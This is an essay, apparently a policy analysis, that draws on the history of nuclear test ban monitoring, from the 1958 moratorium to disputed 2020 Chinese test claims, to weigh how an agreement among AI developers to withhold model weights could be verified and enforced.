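On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. The pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. A fixed starting date for a release agreement would probably cause a similar rush to publish weights.

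American scientists were already studying how a country might cheat. Four days before the Soviet offer, the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958) submitted a report for the National Security Council, with an appendix by the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe on concealing underground explosions. The pause still began without inspectors or an international monitoring network.

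The moratorium was also loosely worded. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on both Eisenhower and his successor, Kennedy, to end the moratorium.

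The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. The announcement made detection unnecessary, but the Soviet Union must have spent months preparing such a large series, and the United States had not prepared an equal response. American underground tests resumed within two weeks, but the main American series in the atmosphere did not start until April 1962. In the repeated game between two developers, a delay of that length makes cheating much more attractive. A developer could prepare a release with even less outside notice, because it only has to upload files.

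The Soviet resumption of testing discredited unverified promises more than it discredited negotiation. In October 1961, Glenn Seaborg, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*, a State Department list of records. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But on 21 November 1961, less than three months after breaking the pause, the Soviet government had agreed to resume the test ban talks in Geneva (Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*).

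Neither side had signed anything, and the United States had already reserved the right to resume testing, so the common account of the episode as simple cheating is overstated. The pause still lasted nearly three years between hostile governments that could not inspect each other. That would be a long time for a release agreement to hold, but one breach would be enough to make a model public permanently.

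### Banning the tests that were easiest to detect, 1963

Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban because small underground tests looked much like earthquakes to distant instruments. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. The negotiators settled for banning the tests that needed no inspection. On 5 August 1963, the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

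The treaty stopped its three original parties from adding fallout to the air, but it did not slow the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, concludes that the treaty helped the two superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. About three-quarters of the world's more than 2,000 tests took place underground, most of them after 1963.

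A release agreement could make the same mistake by banning only public downloads. A developer could then license the weights to several hundred "partners". This might have nearly the same effect as a release, since one of them would probably leak the weights, as someone did with LLaMA. The agreement should therefore limit how many outsiders can hold a withheld model's weights.

France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States secretly monitored the French tests to track France's progress and learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but the National Security Advisor, Henry Kissinger, overruled them (National Security Archive, 2013). Parties to a release agreement could similarly benefit from an outsider's release by fine-tuning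 the outsider's model and publishing a better version. So the rules would need to cover modified versions of other companies' models as well as a developer's own models.

### The 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, a number that did not come from a scientific calculation. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet delegate's account, the delegation left the limit to the two leaders. The delegate expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, partly because a treaty that still allowed one-megaton tests would have been hard to justify to other countries.

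Both governments said they had kept to the limit since 1976, when the treaty was due to take effect. But some American officials and commentators accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, and the dispute helped keep the treaty unratified for 16 years.

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, divides monitoring into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield (the energy released). At 150 kilotons, according to the paper, detection and identification are easy but yield estimation is "remarkably contentious". American instruments measured the strength of the seismic waves, and analysts converted this into a yield using what they had learned from tests in Nevada.

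The rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits them better, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. If the geology added 0.3 to the magnitude of a Soviet test, analysts using the Nevada formula would overestimate its yield by a factor of

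10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A legal 120-kiloton test would then appear to be an illegal 300-kiloton one.

In 1977, the Carter administration began correcting for this difference, which analysts called path bias. Critics saw the correction as a political decision to excuse the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that it made tests of around 300 kilotons appear compliant, and argues that the pattern of tests at one Soviet site still strongly suggested violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blames the accusations of Soviet violations on a failure to account for the geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the accusations were known to be false when first made, because scientists had published the proper method several years before the treaty.

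Even without path bias, measurement error would have made some legal tests near the limit look like violations, so a country that never broke the rule could still expect accusations. American officials in the 1980s put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, meaning a 150-kiloton test could measure anywhere from 75 to 300. If that range is a 95% interval, a 120-kiloton test had about a 26% chance of measuring above the 150-kiloton limit. After ten such tests, the chance that at least one looked like a violation would be about 95%.

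The two governments reduced the uncertainty by measuring each other's explosions at close range. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists went to the Soviet site in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists went to Nevada. The United States set off its explosion on 17 August, and the Soviet Union followed on 14 September. Each team placed a cable near the other side's device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock. Scientists could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, then compare it with the seismic estimate for the same explosion. The results supported the correction for path bias, which strengthened the case of the treaty's defenders.

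The experiment led to ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The final rules kept both methods, with seismic monitoring of all tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. Checks therefore began at a third of the legal limit, which left room for error in the planned yield. The margin below a capability threshold would also leave room for error.

The disputed limit probably still restrained both sides. After 1976, neither carried out anything like the earlier multi-megaton tests, which even a poor yield formula would have shown to be over the limit. An imprecise capability threshold could similarly prevent very large breaches even if the parties disagreed about small ones.

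### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes. States have built most of its monitoring system even though the treaty is not in force. The planned network has 337 facilities, of which 307 had been certified by September 2025, according to a declaration reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, underwater explosions, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismic signal alone usually cannot do.

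If the treaty were in force, a member that suspected a test could request an inspection on the suspected country's territory, but it would need evidence from the network or its own monitoring. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation responsible for the network, sets out a fast procedure in which a 51-member Executive Council, elected by region, would decide.

| Step | Time allowed | Votes needed out of 51 |
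|---|---|---|
| The suspected country explains the event | 72 hours | None |
| The council decides whether to inspect | 96 hours from the request | 30 in favour |
| Inspectors report progress and continue | Report within 25 days | Continues unless 26 vote to stop |
| Inspectors drill for evidence | 72 hours to decide | 26 in favour |
| The inspection runs past 60 days, by up to 70 more | 72 hours to decide | 26 in favour |

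The 30-vote rule makes an inspection hard to start. Even if every member from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe voted yes, the accuser would need 13 more votes. But once inspectors have arrived, a majority must vote to end their work. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council finds that a country abused the procedure, it can suspend that country's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

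Under the treaty, the accuser has to persuade others before anyone checks, which is understandable when inspectors would enter a country's most secret military sites. A check before a model's release burdens the developer much less, because testers examine a file on the developer's machines and a mistaken objection delays the launch by a few weeks. It is therefore more reasonable to require proof from a developer than from a state accused of testing. The treaty's quick deadlines, and its rule that an approved inspection continues unless members vote to stop it, would still be worth copying.

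None of these inspection powers is available yet. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, and 35 have. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing:

- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
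- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the treaty in July 2026, but this brought it no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the named states that must ratify first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. When Russia withdrew its ratification, the chairman of its parliament pointed out that the United States had not ratified in 23 years. Russian officials have promised not to test unless the United States does.

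This requirement for universal participation has worked badly. Such a rule is meant to remove the gain from staying out, but nearly every country stopped testing anyway, so those that stayed out already had most of the benefit. The rule gave each of the 44 countries a veto and little reason to hurry. The list also names countries that had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, and members can't propose amendments until the treaty is in force. An equivalent list of AI developers drawn up in 2022 would have left out DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023. This is another reason to define a release agreement's essential members by their recent models rather than by name.

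The ban has had more effect than its legal status suggests. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. In the three decades since, there have been ten by the usual count, two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea. The end of the Cold War and the availability of a substitute for testing explain part of the fall. American weapons scientists now rely on supercomputer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives crush plutonium without starting a chain reaction. Hosted access could similarly be a substitute for publication when developers withhold their weights.

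### How monitors and governments responded to North Korea

North Korea tested in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017. The monitoring network detected every test, and the 2025 declaration cites this as evidence that the system works. Yields rose from less than one kiloton in the first test to well over 100 in the last, so North Korea still learned how to build much larger bombs from the tests that were detected.

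North Korea had never signed the treaty, so the punishment came from the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions five days after the first test and tightened them after each later one. Eight days after the sixth test, it limited oil supplies to North Korea and banned the country's textile exports. The penalties were fast and heavy by diplomatic standards, but North Korea tested again after each of the first five rounds.

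North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, and the sanctions may have contributed. It may also have stopped because it had learned what it needed, in which case the sanctions came too late to prevent the harm. They have also become harder to enforce. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored compliance. A bond held by a neutral bank would not depend on rival governments cooperating for decades.

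A test ban can survive a country that insists on testing, though. North Korea's tests did not lead other countries to resume their own, since its bombs did not make their weapons obsolete and the tests did not reveal its designs to everyone else.

### Accusations and announcements since 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests American warheads, while the military tests the missiles that carry them.

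Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that experts agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full explosive tests. Those countries would then have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has tested more than 1,000 times, so it gains more than most countries from a ban that stops others from learning. A release agreement, by contrast, would place the largest burden on Chinese companies, so Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return.

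At a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 2026, an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which cushions the blast and weakens the seismic waves. Scientists think a large enough cavity can reduce the signal by a factor of about 70, so a 300-ton explosion might look like a four-ton one.

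Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from the area of China's test site. He saw little chance that it was anything but an explosion. He also argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it ran no tests while its rivals could run small ones that it could not detect.

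NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, thought the signal was consistent with an explosion but too weak to rule out a natural event. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause with confidence. Its head, Robert Floyd, said both were well below the level at which the network usually detects tests, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. China denied the accusation and said Washington was inventing a pretext for tests of its own.

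The public evidence cannot settle the matter. A ban on all nuclear explosions forbids tests too small for the network to detect reliably. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control expert who co-hosts the podcast, also told NPR that the treaty does not define "explosion", and that China and Russia may believe it permits very small chain reactions. The United States holds that any chain reaction breaks the ban.

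Since then, the United States has worked on detecting hidden tests. On 30 September 2026, the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The blast took place in a large cavity about 300 metres down, to imitate decoupling, according to Türkiye's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusation against China.

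The United States had not said by then whether it would resume explosive tests. In mid-November, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency said it was "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing and promised proportionate countermeasures if anyone else began, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*. Days later, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Each side's restraint still depends on believing that the others are not testing, and the argument over 2020 has made that harder to believe.

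### What nuclear verification suggests for AI

The closest published comparison is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker reviews how countries verified three types of nuclear agreement and asks whether they could verify limits on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that countries managed successfully in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

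The test ban network illustrates this second idea because states built it and learned to use it while the treaty was stalled. Developers could likewise agree on test methods and notice of releases before agreeing to withhold anything. But Baker writes about the development of models, where inspectors can look for large collections of chips. Once weights are public, they can run on many scattered machines, so his optimism does not extend to controlling a model after release.

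A common objection to nuclear comparisons is that nuclear weapons belong to a few governments, while AI is a commercial product with millions of users. Few people outside the weapons laboratories lose anything when a nuclear test does not happen, but businesses, researchers and defenders against hackers all lose something when a developer withholds weights. A release agreement would therefore need stronger evidence of danger to justify each restriction than a test ban would.

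### Comparing the two kinds of agreement

| Feature | Test ban | Release agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Hours for a large test, perhaps never for a small hidden one | Immediate for a public release, difficult for a private transfer |
| Who gains the ability | The country that tested | Anyone who can run the model |
| Parties | States, eight of which have tested | Companies, which can start up, merge or close |
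| Threshold | Energy released, a physical quantity | A judgement based on test scores |
| Effect of an outsider's breach | Most of the ban's value remains | Little value remains for that level of ability |

Public releases are easier to detect than nuclear tests. A country can muffle a small explosion, a technique called decoupling, but a developer cannot hide a public release, because a model that nobody can find has not reached the public. The closest equivalent to decoupling is handing the weights privately to a few customers or a friendly government. Attribution is sometimes harder for weights. Seismologists can locate a test, and the country that controls the site is almost always responsible. With a leaked file, it may be possible to identify the model but not who leaked it.

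The largest difference between testing a nuclear weapon and publishing a model's weights is who gains the knowledge. A country that tests learns something its rivals do not, and it needs years to turn this into weapons. During that time other governments can negotiate, impose sanctions or strengthen their defences. A developer that publishes weights already has the model's abilities, and the release gives them to everyone else at once. Unlike a test ban, a release agreement therefore limits what other people can do rather than what the developer can learn.

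This also changes what happens after a violation. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States could respond in kind and learn from its own tests. A developer that responded to a release by publishing its own model would mostly help attackers. After North Korea's first test, the ban still had a great deal to prevent, including the country's next five tests, but a first release removes nearly all the protection for that level of ability. The parties could only start again with more capable models.

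States are more stable parties to an agreement than companies. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its treaty obligations, but a start-up can fail and its weights may pass to a buyer who never signed anything. Test bans solve part of this problem by binding governments. Article III of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires each member to forbid companies and individuals on its territory to carry out nuclear explosions. A release treaty could copy this clause, so that a new developer would be bound from the day it was founded.

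The treaty also lets a member withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period gives the other members time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure. In a release agreement, a notice period would help only if the departing developer still had to withhold its weights until the period ended, so its bond should stay in escrow until then.

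Thresholds are the weakest part of the comparison. A 120-kiloton explosion releases the same energy whoever measures it, yet the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about the yields of Soviet tests. New measurements could settle that dispute. A model's hacking ability has no such fixed value, so a later test can always reopen a dispute about it.

Developers could use the method of the Joint Verification Experiment now, and more cheaply than the governments did. Evaluators from the United States, China and elsewhere could all download the same published model, such as GLM-5.3, and measure it without visiting a secret site. They would learn how far apart their scores were and how much of the gap came from differences in tools, number of attempts or task wording. They could repeat the exercise every few months as their methods improved, and use the results to set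 the safety margin before any company had an unreleased model at stake.
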